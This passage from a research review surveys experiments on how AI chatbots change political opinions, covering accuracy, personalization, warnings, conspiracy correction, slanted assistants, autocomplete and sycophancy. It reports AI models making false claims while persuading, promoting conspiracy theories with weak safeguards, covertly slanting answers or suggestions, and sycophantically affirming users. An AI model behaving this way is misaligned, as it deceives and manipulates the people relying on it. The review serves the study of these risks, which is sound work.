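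Dense information may be less useful when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which it was better at changing attitudes than at producing political action. For an experiment on charitable giving, they therefore told Claude Opus 4.6 to concentrate on what a donation achieves. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The researchers did not test Claude with other kinds of facts, so the results don't show how much the choice of facts contributed.

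### Persuasion and accuracy

Information density includes false claims as well as true ones. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each of the 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Its scores agreed well with those of the professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84). The average score was 77, and 81 percent of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

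Accuracy was lower in some of the most persuasive conditions. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop, from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. This may be because a chatbot that has to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones.

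The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, training, instruction and personalization. Conversations with this combination moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6, and 30 percent of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent. A typical participant would therefore have read six or seven inaccurate claims rather than one.

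Greater persuasiveness did not always come with lower accuracy, as the table shows.

| Comparison | Persuasion, points | Accurate claims, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o against August 2024 GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models with a reward model against those without | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models trained on persuasive conversations against those without | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
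| Llama told to invent information against Llama told to use facts | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

Training on persuasive conversations made the open models more accurate without making them less persuasive. Among open models with identical post-training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. So the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy seems to come from particular ways of increasing persuasion, such as telling a model to give more facts. Better models or training might reduce it.

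The last row of the table shows a test of whether false claims persuade people better than true ones. Llama was no more persuasive when told to invent information, which suggests that inaccuracy is a by-product of producing many claims. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from an analysis across all the conditions, in which having more inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

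People also seem bad at noticing inaccurate claims. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy persuasive systems, because audiences do little to penalize false claims.

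Accuracy can also depend on which side a chatbot argues for. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those supporting the left-leaning one in all three countries. The models' training material or the arguments available for each candidate could explain the difference. Political bias in the fact-checkers or their sources could also explain part of it. Chen and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when arguing for liberal positions, but this doesn't show which explanation is right because it concerns persuasion rather than accuracy.

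### Personalization

Personalization means fitting a message to what the sender knows about the individual recipient. Many people worry that AI will make it cheap to do this for every voter, and some early experiments supported the concern. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT tailored to a person's psychological profile were more influential than untailored messages. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found that political ads were more persuasive when tailored to personality.

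Other experiments found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to individuals. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 information about each participant and had it write a political message on the spot. The messages persuaded people, but not detectably more than generic ones did. Argyle and colleagues found the same with their own customized messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed with critics who had warned against reading too much into the first of these findings. They had tested one model and one way of instructing it, and they expected later research to find some advantage.

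The best-known evidence that personalization makes chatbots more persuasive is weaker than it first appeared. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's demographic details. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. But this figure compares a personalized chatbot with people, so it mixes the effect of personalization with the effect of using AI.

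The effect of personalization is the difference between GPT-4 with the personal details and GPT-4 without them, which the article originally reported as significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found a calculation error and replaced that result in *Author Correction*. In the corrected analysis, personalization raised the odds of greater agreement by an estimated 49 percent, with an interval from −3 to +128 percent, which is consistent with either no benefit or a very large one.

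The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were large enough to detect a much smaller effect. The experiments tested three kinds of personalization. In the first, the chatbot received the person's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. In the second, the researchers trained models on conversations that included these details and nine other facts, such as age, party and political knowledge. In the third, a reward model used the same information to choose replies. Personalization added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than a point in any experiment.

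An effect of that size would be almost impossible to detect with 900 people, so the null results do not contradict it. The larger effects in some early studies may be partly luck, or they may reflect a different task. A short ad has one chance to get the right message across, so knowing the reader's personality may help. In a conversation, even a chatbot with no prior information about the person can respond to what they say. Experiments on personalized chatbots measure only what the extra information adds to that. People may also respond similarly to the same arguments.

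### Warnings, perceived bias and labels

People are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot favors the other political side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one common economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 tried to change each person's mind in three exchanges. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Others read the same message with true details about the political donations of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his million-dollar donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

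Without a message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter message and by 0.86 after the longer one, which reduced persuasion by 28 percent (interval 16 to 40). The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 percent. Participants who read the longer message wrote more and argued back more, so they do not seem to have simply stopped paying attention. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. A message saying that AI systems may have biases, without naming a side, made no detectable difference.

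A warning can make a chatbot less persuasive without mentioning a political party. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans to test a short warning that language models can sound confident while being wrong, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Participants then talked with a chatbot that usually argued against their view on housing or another political topic. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48 percent (interval 37 to 59). In the second experiment, also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference.

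The 48 percent figure depends on how the results are combined. Orchinik and Rand averaged the percentage reductions across topics and conditions. Measured in points, the warning reduced attitude change by an average of 2.1, from an average of 8.4 without it, which would make the reduction closer to a quarter. Both averages are imprecise, especially the second. The warning clearly helped, but it is less certain that it halves persuasion in general. It did not significantly reduce overall trust in AI, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's messages about party bias reduced it slightly.

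Labels that only identify a message as AI-made appear to be less useful than the warnings that worked, which gave people a reason to suspect a motive. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, research has not found that such labels make messages less persuasive. A long-standing theory in psychology holds that people resist persuasion when they recognize it, but these labels identify who wrote a message without revealing the writer's motive.

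Even a warning about motives may not be enough to protect people from persuasion. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people pop-up warnings alongside political ads tailored to their personality, and the tailored ads were still more persuasive. Warnings can also make people resist good arguments. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot defended the consensus among economists and was instructed not to invent evidence, so the people who resisted it were more likely to keep a mistaken belief.

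## Chatbots that correct false beliefs or teach political facts

A persuasive chatbot can leave people better informed. In one test, participants gave up mistaken beliefs about the economy after talking with one. Researchers have tested this effect most thoroughly on belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists thought a brief presentation of evidence could not reduce for long.

### Correcting conspiracy beliefs

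Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers discuss a theory of their own choosing with GPT-4 Turbo. The procedure had four steps:

1. The participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it.
2. A language model condensed this into a single statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
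3. Over several exchanges, GPT-4 Turbo answered the specific evidence the participant had given.
4. The participant rated the same statement again straight afterwards, and the researchers followed the change over two months.

Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A fall of that size would take someone from 80 to 64, so the typical believer still believed the theory, but with less confidence. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too.

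This effect is more durable than the changes in policy attitudes described earlier, about two fifths of which remained after a month. One possible reason is that people often hear new arguments about tuition or immigration, but few come across new arguments that the moon landing was faked. Another is that believers may not rely on a piece of evidence again once they have seen it refuted.

A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the chatbot's claims true, 0.8 percent misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The most persuasive chatbots in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were much less accurate. A chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory usually has plenty of true material to draw on, which a chatbot assigned a side in a policy dispute may not.

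In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the 2024 article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the article's screening rules did not match those in the analysis code, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues reran the analysis from the raw data and reported results of the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size, which *Science* then began to evaluate. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The exact figures may change a little, but the main finding does not depend on the faulty dataset.

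### Why the corrections work

The original experiments left several explanations open. Participants might have trusted the AI because it seemed neutral, enjoyed a conversation in which nobody judged them, or been worn down by long replies. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these possibilities in two experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the procedure at a time.

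Most of the changes made no substantial difference. The chatbot still reduced belief when the researchers told participants beforehand that it would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or instructed the chatbot to inform rather than persuade. Halving the length of its replies or replacing the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's evidence also made little difference. The only change that greatly weakened the effect was telling the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning, although that version still told people that their theory was false.

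The statement that participants rated often included their own evidence, so a lower rating might have meant only that they now found the argument weak, not that they found the theory less likely. The researchers checked for this, and belief fell about as much when the statement left the evidence out. In the second experiment, a control group talked with the AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Everyone in the analysis had started with a rating of 50 or above, so some ratings would have fallen anyway, and the comparison with the control group accounts for this.

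The finding of "no substantial difference" does not rule out smaller differences. The altered versions in the first experiment had between 127 and 164 participants each, and Costello and colleagues chose these numbers to detect a halving of the effect. The experiment could easily have missed a loss of a fifth or a quarter. This may be why length and format seem to matter less here than in the experiments on political issues.

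Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether the messenger matters. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking with an AI tool and others that they were talking with a human expert. They also varied whether the AI wrote in a human-like conversational tone. Belief in conspiracy theories fell in every group, with no significant differences between groups. The effect does not seem to depend on people thinking the corrections come from a machine. This suggests that a human with the same facts at hand might do as well, though few people could have those facts ready for every theory a stranger might bring up.

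Conversations with AI have also weakened beliefs tied to party and prejudice. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than a control conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Tailoring the arguments to a person's values worked about as well as tailoring the information. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, reports a similar experiment with 1,224 people, in which conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories relative to control groups.

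All of these people had agreed to take part in a study. In everyday life, a committed believer would have to choose to talk with a chatbot built to prove them wrong, and the experiments do not measure how many would.

### Learning about issues and ballot measures

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics are looking something up, so it is natural to compare chatbots with search engines. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In a series of trials, they randomly assigned 2,858 people to research political issues either with a chatbot or by searching the internet themselves. They counted knowledge as greater belief in true statements and less belief in false ones.

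Both groups learned the same amount, across different issues, models and instructions to the chatbot. In a separate survey of 2,499 people, the team found that 13 percent of eligible UK voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote. If those voters would otherwise have searched the internet, the trials provide no evidence that switching left them more misinformed. The trials provide less evidence about people who would otherwise have looked up nothing, or about chatbots whose operators want to mislead.

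In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot restricted to official information from California's voter guide for the November 2024 ballot. They randomly assigned California voters to answer questions about ballot initiatives with either the chatbot or the digital version of the guide, and surveyed them three times in the weeks around election day. The experiment focused on three initiatives that citizens had put on the ballot. In their October 2024 plan, the researchers said they would measure what voters knew in the short and medium term and how much effort it took to find out.

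Ash and colleagues report an improvement among participants who had BallotBot, but the design has limited power to detect one. Both groups had the same official facts, so the experiment measures only what the chatbot adds to the guide. If the guide alone produces half of the combined effect, the difference between the groups is half what it would be if the comparison group had no guide, and detecting it takes about four times as many participants. Effects on turnout or on knowledge some weeks later would probably be smaller still, so a null result on either would not show that the chatbot had no effect.

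Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a similar guide based on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site on elections. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less animosity toward the other party than people who used their preferred source. Their chosen candidates also matched their policy preferences better.

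One possible measure of an informed vote is how well a voter's positions match their candidate's. It favors neither side, but the match can improve in two ways. A voter can learn where the candidates stand and pick the closer one, or learn where their favorite candidate stands and adopt that position. Lenz's research suggests that the second is common. Only the first would mean that the guide had helped people vote for what they already wanted.

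### Moving people toward the middle

Some researchers have used chatbots to make opinions more moderate. In two experiments reported in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) used GPT-4o to try to move people toward the midpoint of a seven-point scale, excluding those who were already there.

The first experiment, in December 2024, was about US support for Ukraine. The 811 participants rated their views on a scale from stopping all support (1) to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win (7), with keeping support at its current level as the midpoint. Each participant could talk with a chatbot for six minutes. The depolarizing chatbot was given the person's starting position and two sets of fact-checked arguments, one for moving conservatives toward the center and one for moving liberals there.

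People who talked with this chatbot ended up 0.39 scale points closer to the midpoint than the control group did (standard error 0.07). Most people in both groups did not change their answer, so the average difference comes from larger shifts by a minority. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15 percent, from 1.86 points to 1.58.

Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to make people feel validated and leave them more confident in their existing view. Comparing the moderating chatbot with one that reinforces people's views could exaggerate the moderating chatbot's effect. This probably mattered little, because the gap between liberals and conservatives did not change in the control group.

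About a month later, Walter invited the participants to a survey that looked unrelated, with a different researcher's name and a new design. Seventy percent took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. They had no obvious reason to connect the two surveys, so a wish to please the researcher is unlikely to explain the effect. Participants said they better understood people with very different opinions, but their feelings toward those people did not improve.

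The second experiment, in August 2025, compared three ways of delivering the same arguments about reducing immigration. People talked with GPT-4o, talked with a person from the other side who would earn a dollar for persuading them, or read the arguments as a list.

| Format | People persuaded or informed | Change in distance from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Written list | 277 | Largest reduction (p < 0.001) |
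| GPT-4o | 287 | Moderate reduction (p = 0.016) |
| Paid human persuader | 283 | Smallest reduction, not significant (p = 0.143) |

The differences between the formats were not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no evidence that a chatbot depolarizes people better than a page of text. It also doesn't show how well any of the formats worked, because Walter included no untreated group this time. Everyone started away from the midpoint, so some would have drifted toward it just by answering twice. Only the first experiment provides evidence that the effect lasts.

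Moving people to the midpoint is persuasion, even if every argument is true. Walter set that goal before the conversation began, and the chatbot's arguments depended on each person's position. Someone who wanted to end aid to Ukraine heard reasons to continue it, while someone who wanted to give far more heard reasons for restraint, so the two could leave with opposite impressions of the evidence.

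Walter defends the midpoint as a natural neutral reference, since people who agree that polarization is harmful would not agree on any particular policy. The midpoint was also the most popular answer before the exclusions. But its meaning depends on how the survey question is worded. On the Ukraine question, the midpoint was existing policy, so if the amount of aid had changed, the chatbot would have been arguing for something different even without any new facts about the war.

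Participants reported learning more than the control group did, and in the second experiment those who felt they had learned more also tended to change their opinions more. A test of whether chatbots inform people would give everyone both sets of arguments, measure what they knew afterwards, and let them reach any opinion. It would also include people whose opinions started in the middle, since good information might move some of them away from it.

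### Arguing for a false belief

If a chatbot can use facts and arguments to talk people out of a conspiracy theory, it might also be able to use false or misleading claims to talk them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans (*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 2026). Each participant discussed a theory they were uncertain about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it.

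A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards was as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. The standard version produced similar results, so the safeguards did little to prevent it from promoting them. Participants rated the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy more favorably than the one that argued against it.

Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, while the 2024 corrections had worked with almost entirely accurate claims. The advantage of true beliefs therefore seems to depend on rules about what a chatbot may say rather than on people's ability to spot falsehoods during the conversation. Such rules don't fully protect people, because someone can still mislead with true statements by leaving others out.

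A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs, but people misled outside an experiment may never have such a conversation.

The symmetry applies to people who were unsure to begin with. They had about as much room to move up as down, and probably no strong reasons for either view. The participants in the 2024 experiments already believed their theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did not run the matching test, which would be to argue people out of something true that they firmly believe and can support with evidence.

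Newer models may also be less likely to defend false claims. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the conspiracy theories. But a model's refusals protect only the people who use that model, and anyone can modify an open model so that it no longer refuses.

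## Opinion drift from slanted or agreeable assistants

Most of the chatbots described so far had instructions to change a particular opinion, and people could usually tell what they were arguing for. In everyday use, people ask an assistant to explain a ballot question or help with a post, and their views might still change. Opinion drift is a gradual change of view through use of a system with no stated aim to persuade. A company or government could cause it deliberately, or it could result accidentally from a model's training.

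Drift differs from overt persuasion because the user may not suspect a slant. People talking with a campaign's chatbot can allow for the campaign's motives, but they may see no reason for similar caution when they ask a general assistant about a housing bill. Drift is also harder to tell apart from learning, because an accurate summary of the bill might change someone's mind too. One test is to give two similar groups of people versions of the same assistant with opposite slants. The facts about the bill are the same for both groups, so if their opinions end up different, the slant must have caused at least part of the change.

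An assistant could cause opinion drift by slanting its answers, suggesting wording that favors one side, or agreeing with whatever the user already thinks.

### Slanted answers

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, each a version of GPT-3.5 with a hidden liberal or conservative slant, or with no added slant. Participants knew only that they would be doing tasks with an AI.

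In one task, participants used the assistant to learn about two obscure topics. One was something liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife protection law. The other was something conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end by divorce. About four in five participants began by asking what the topic was, much as they might with a search engine.

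On the conservative topics, Democrats moved toward whichever side their assistant favored, and Republicans became less supportive after using the liberal one. On the liberal topics, the conservative assistant made people in both parties less supportive and roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative shift, compared with the neutral assistant. The neutral assistant made people more supportive on these topics, and the liberal one had no more effect than that. The increase may have come from learning about the topics, since many people would approve of a wildlife law once they knew what it did.

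In the other task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services. After getting the assistant's feedback, they could change their budget. The table shows the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, for people whose assistant leaned against their party.

| Participants and assistant | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
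| Democrats, conservative assistant | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal assistant | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All eight changes went in the direction of the slant, but only four differed significantly from the changes people made with the neutral assistant. The slanted assistants used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different things. For example, the conservative assistant talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness.

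When asked afterwards, 54 percent of the people with a slanted assistant recognized the slant, and they seem to have been influenced about as much as those who did not. This is weak evidence that awareness offers no protection, because the groups were small and people who notice a slant may differ in other ways from people who miss it. DiGiuseppe and Robison provide better evidence: they tested randomized warnings about party bias and found that the warnings reduced persuasion.

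The slant in this experiment was also strong. Fisher and colleagues told the models which position to take on each topic, so the models were closer to undisclosed advocates than to the assistants most people use. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) studied ordinary models during the contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In five exchanges, 695 registered voters discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The models were not told to persuade anyone, but their replies tended to favor Biden. A control group of 240 voters instead wrote down their own thoughts on political questions.

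Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation, and Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Compared with the control group, the increase was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model. Each openly persuasive chatbot in the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues had a similar effect.

Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead in vote choice grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The increase looks much larger because they counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter.

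The models' slant may not explain all of this shift, because nobody in the experiment discussed the candidates with a neutral model. Llama 3, which favored Biden most strongly, moved undecided voters the most, raising their average for Biden from 50 to 57, but it moved Trump supporters the least, from 6.8 to 7.6. GPT-4 Turbo, the least slanted of the three, moved Trump supporters from 8.2 to 11.5. Some Trump supporters complained of bias and became firmer in their support for him, so an obvious slant may put opponents off.

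A model can also lean in different directions on different issues. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that models looked moderate overall because strongly partisan positions on particular topics canceled out. Voters who discussed an issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points toward the model's measured position on that issue. People who knew language models well or followed the news closely were no less affected. The same assistant might therefore move someone left on one issue and right on another. The size of these shifts depends on the slant of the chatbots people use, which audits try to measure.

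### Suggested wording

A writing assistant can influence what people say before they have finished thinking about it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue to some participants that social media is good for society and to others that it is bad. People could accept its suggestions word by word or ignore them.

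People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely to argue for it in their posts as a control group that wrote without help, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey after the writing task, 45 percent of people with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Each assistant shifted attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations.

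Some participants probably accepted suggestions to save time, since the effect on the posts was largest among those who finished quickly. But the effect also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes writing, and on average participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves.

Few participants noticed the slant. Of those whose assistant shared their view, 10 percent said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those whose assistant contradicted it. Jakesch and colleagues also asked people at the end what they had thought before the task, and these answers had shifted toward the assistant's side by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people may have misremembered their earlier opinion, which would make it hard for them to notice that it had changed.

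*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some had suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favored testing, and others read a list of the model's arguments before writing. People who had the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than the control group did. This difference is a little over a tenth of the scale's range, comparable to the effect of many openly persuasive conversations. The list had a smaller effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the change.

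About 30 percent of the people given suggestions accepted none of them, yet their attitudes shifted too. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because people chose whether to accept any suggestions.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who got slanted suggestions from GPT-4 moved toward the views in those suggestions, while those who wrote without help did not. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

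Williams-Ceci gives three possible explanations for how writing a sentence could change the view behind it:

- **Self-perception:** people work out what they think partly from what they have done. Someone who has just written that the death penalty is cruel may conclude that they oppose it.
- **Cognitive dissonance:** people feel uncomfortable about having written something they do not believe, and they adjust the belief to fit.
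- **Biased scanning:** writing for one side brings its arguments to mind, and they are still there when the survey asks for an opinion.

The experiments were not designed to tell these explanations apart, but how long the change would last depends on which one is right. If biased scanning is responsible, much of the effect could disappear once other arguments come to mind, as Zaller's account of survey answers would predict.

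Suggestions can also affect an essay without appearing in it. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which combined interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, describes how reading and judging suggestions replaced some of the writers' own thinking. Many turned to the suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then developed their essays in the direction a suggestion had given them. They still felt fully in control because they could edit the text. This would help explain why attitudes shifted even among people who accepted no suggested words.

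People often leave the AI's text as it is. In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave an AI their rating of a political proposition, bullet points or a paragraph. The AI turned this into a paragraph expressing their opinion, which they could edit until it was right. They changed it only 23 percent of the time, and most of the changes were minor. Approving a paragraph does not mean the writer's opinion has changed, but it makes the AI's wording more likely to become part of the opinion they express.

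In the autocomplete experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped." By contrast, the warning tested by Orchinik and Rand clearly reduced the influence of openly persuasive chatbots.

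People who expect a chatbot to argue with them can read skeptically and answer back, but someone writing an essay sees each suggestion mid-sentence, while thinking about what to say next, and may have forgotten the warning by then. Williams-Ceci says warnings might need to appear beside the suggestions. The wording could also matter. Science News compares one of the warnings to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and a general message about AI bias also failed in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment.

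### Agreement with the user

Rathje, Ye and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 Americans to test whether an agreeable chatbot makes political views more extreme. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their view, one that questioned it, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked with the chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

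After a brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme attitudes and felt more certain of them. Talking with a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

In the third experiment, some versions of the sycophantic chatbot gave facts that supported the person's view, while others only praised it. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for the more extreme and certain attitudes, and the praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Sycophantic chatbots therefore seem to influence political opinions largely by selecting evidence, as slanted ones do, except that the slant depends on the user's existing view.

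*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains mathematically why this could mislead even someone who reasons well. Suppose a person thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a rent cap reduces construction. Suppose also that any given study would support this view 80 percent of the time if it were true and 40 percent of the time if it were false. Each supporting study should then double the odds, so two would raise the person's confidence from 60 to 86 percent. But if the assistant chose the studies because they fit the person's view, it could have found two supporting studies whether or not the view was true. The studies would then be no evidence, and the person should have stayed at 60 percent. Someone who does not know how the assistant chose the studies cannot make that correction.

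The analysis comes with an experiment in which people tried to discover a rule about numbers. An ordinary GPT model behaved like one instructed to confirm the user's guess, and the 105 people who used the ordinary model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds. The task was not political, but the result suggests that an assistant may confirm people's guesses and make them more confident without being told to.

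In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 ordinary models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. The tests were about personal conduct, so the figure does not measure how often the models would agree with a political opinion.

People may trust an agreeable chatbot more because they don't see it as taking a side. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, participants were also much less likely to notice a slant that matched their own view. A person looking for a fair source could therefore choose a chatbot that agrees with them and reject one that points out real problems with their argument.

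Companies that want users to come back have a reason to make their assistants pleasant, but this can make the assistants worse at correcting mistakes. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* measures this by asking a model the same question twice, once on its own and once with a user's wrong answer added. If the model answers correctly the first time but then switches to the user's answer, the error must come from agreeing with the user rather than from a lack of knowledge. As the title indicates, training a model to be warmer can make such errors more common.

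### Effects over days and weeks

The experiments on political attitudes in this section show that an assistant can move opinions within a session without announcing an aim to persuade. They do not show drift over time, which would require the changes to last and build up, or at least to recur often enough to offset fading. Researchers have followed people using sycophantic and personalized assistants over longer periods, but mostly on personal topics.

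In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Every other day, participants discussed matters such as relationships and careers with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. A fourth group used no AI for the study. People who used the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it, but they did not become more certain of their views over time, and they were no more certain than people using the neutral AI. They also did not become significantly more likely to rate themselves above the average person.

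This suggests that the effects Rathje and colleagues found after one agreeable conversation do not necessarily accumulate. But the two sets of experiments differ in subject as well as length. People may respond differently when the subject is their own life. A sycophantic AI discussing a personal dilemma may also offer mostly validation, which had less effect on political attitudes than one-sided facts did.

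The sycophantic AI did change where people wanted to go for advice. The gap between its users' willingness to ask the AI and to ask close friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than in the neutral group. Its users were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that friends and family normally provide some of the disagreement that limits an AI's influence. People who take political questions to an agreeable chatbot instead may hear fewer objections.

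*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personalization adds to the effects of repeated use. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered the earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long survey, and a third had no personal information. Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day and came to rate it as more competent and useful, at a similar rate with all three versions.

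Personalization made people less willing to take the chatbot's advice at first, perhaps because it seemed intrusive. Willingness rose over the five days with every version, fastest among people whose chatbot had the survey profile. Neither kind of personalization made people more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a final test. The results fit the earlier finding that personal details add little to a chatbot's political persuasiveness.

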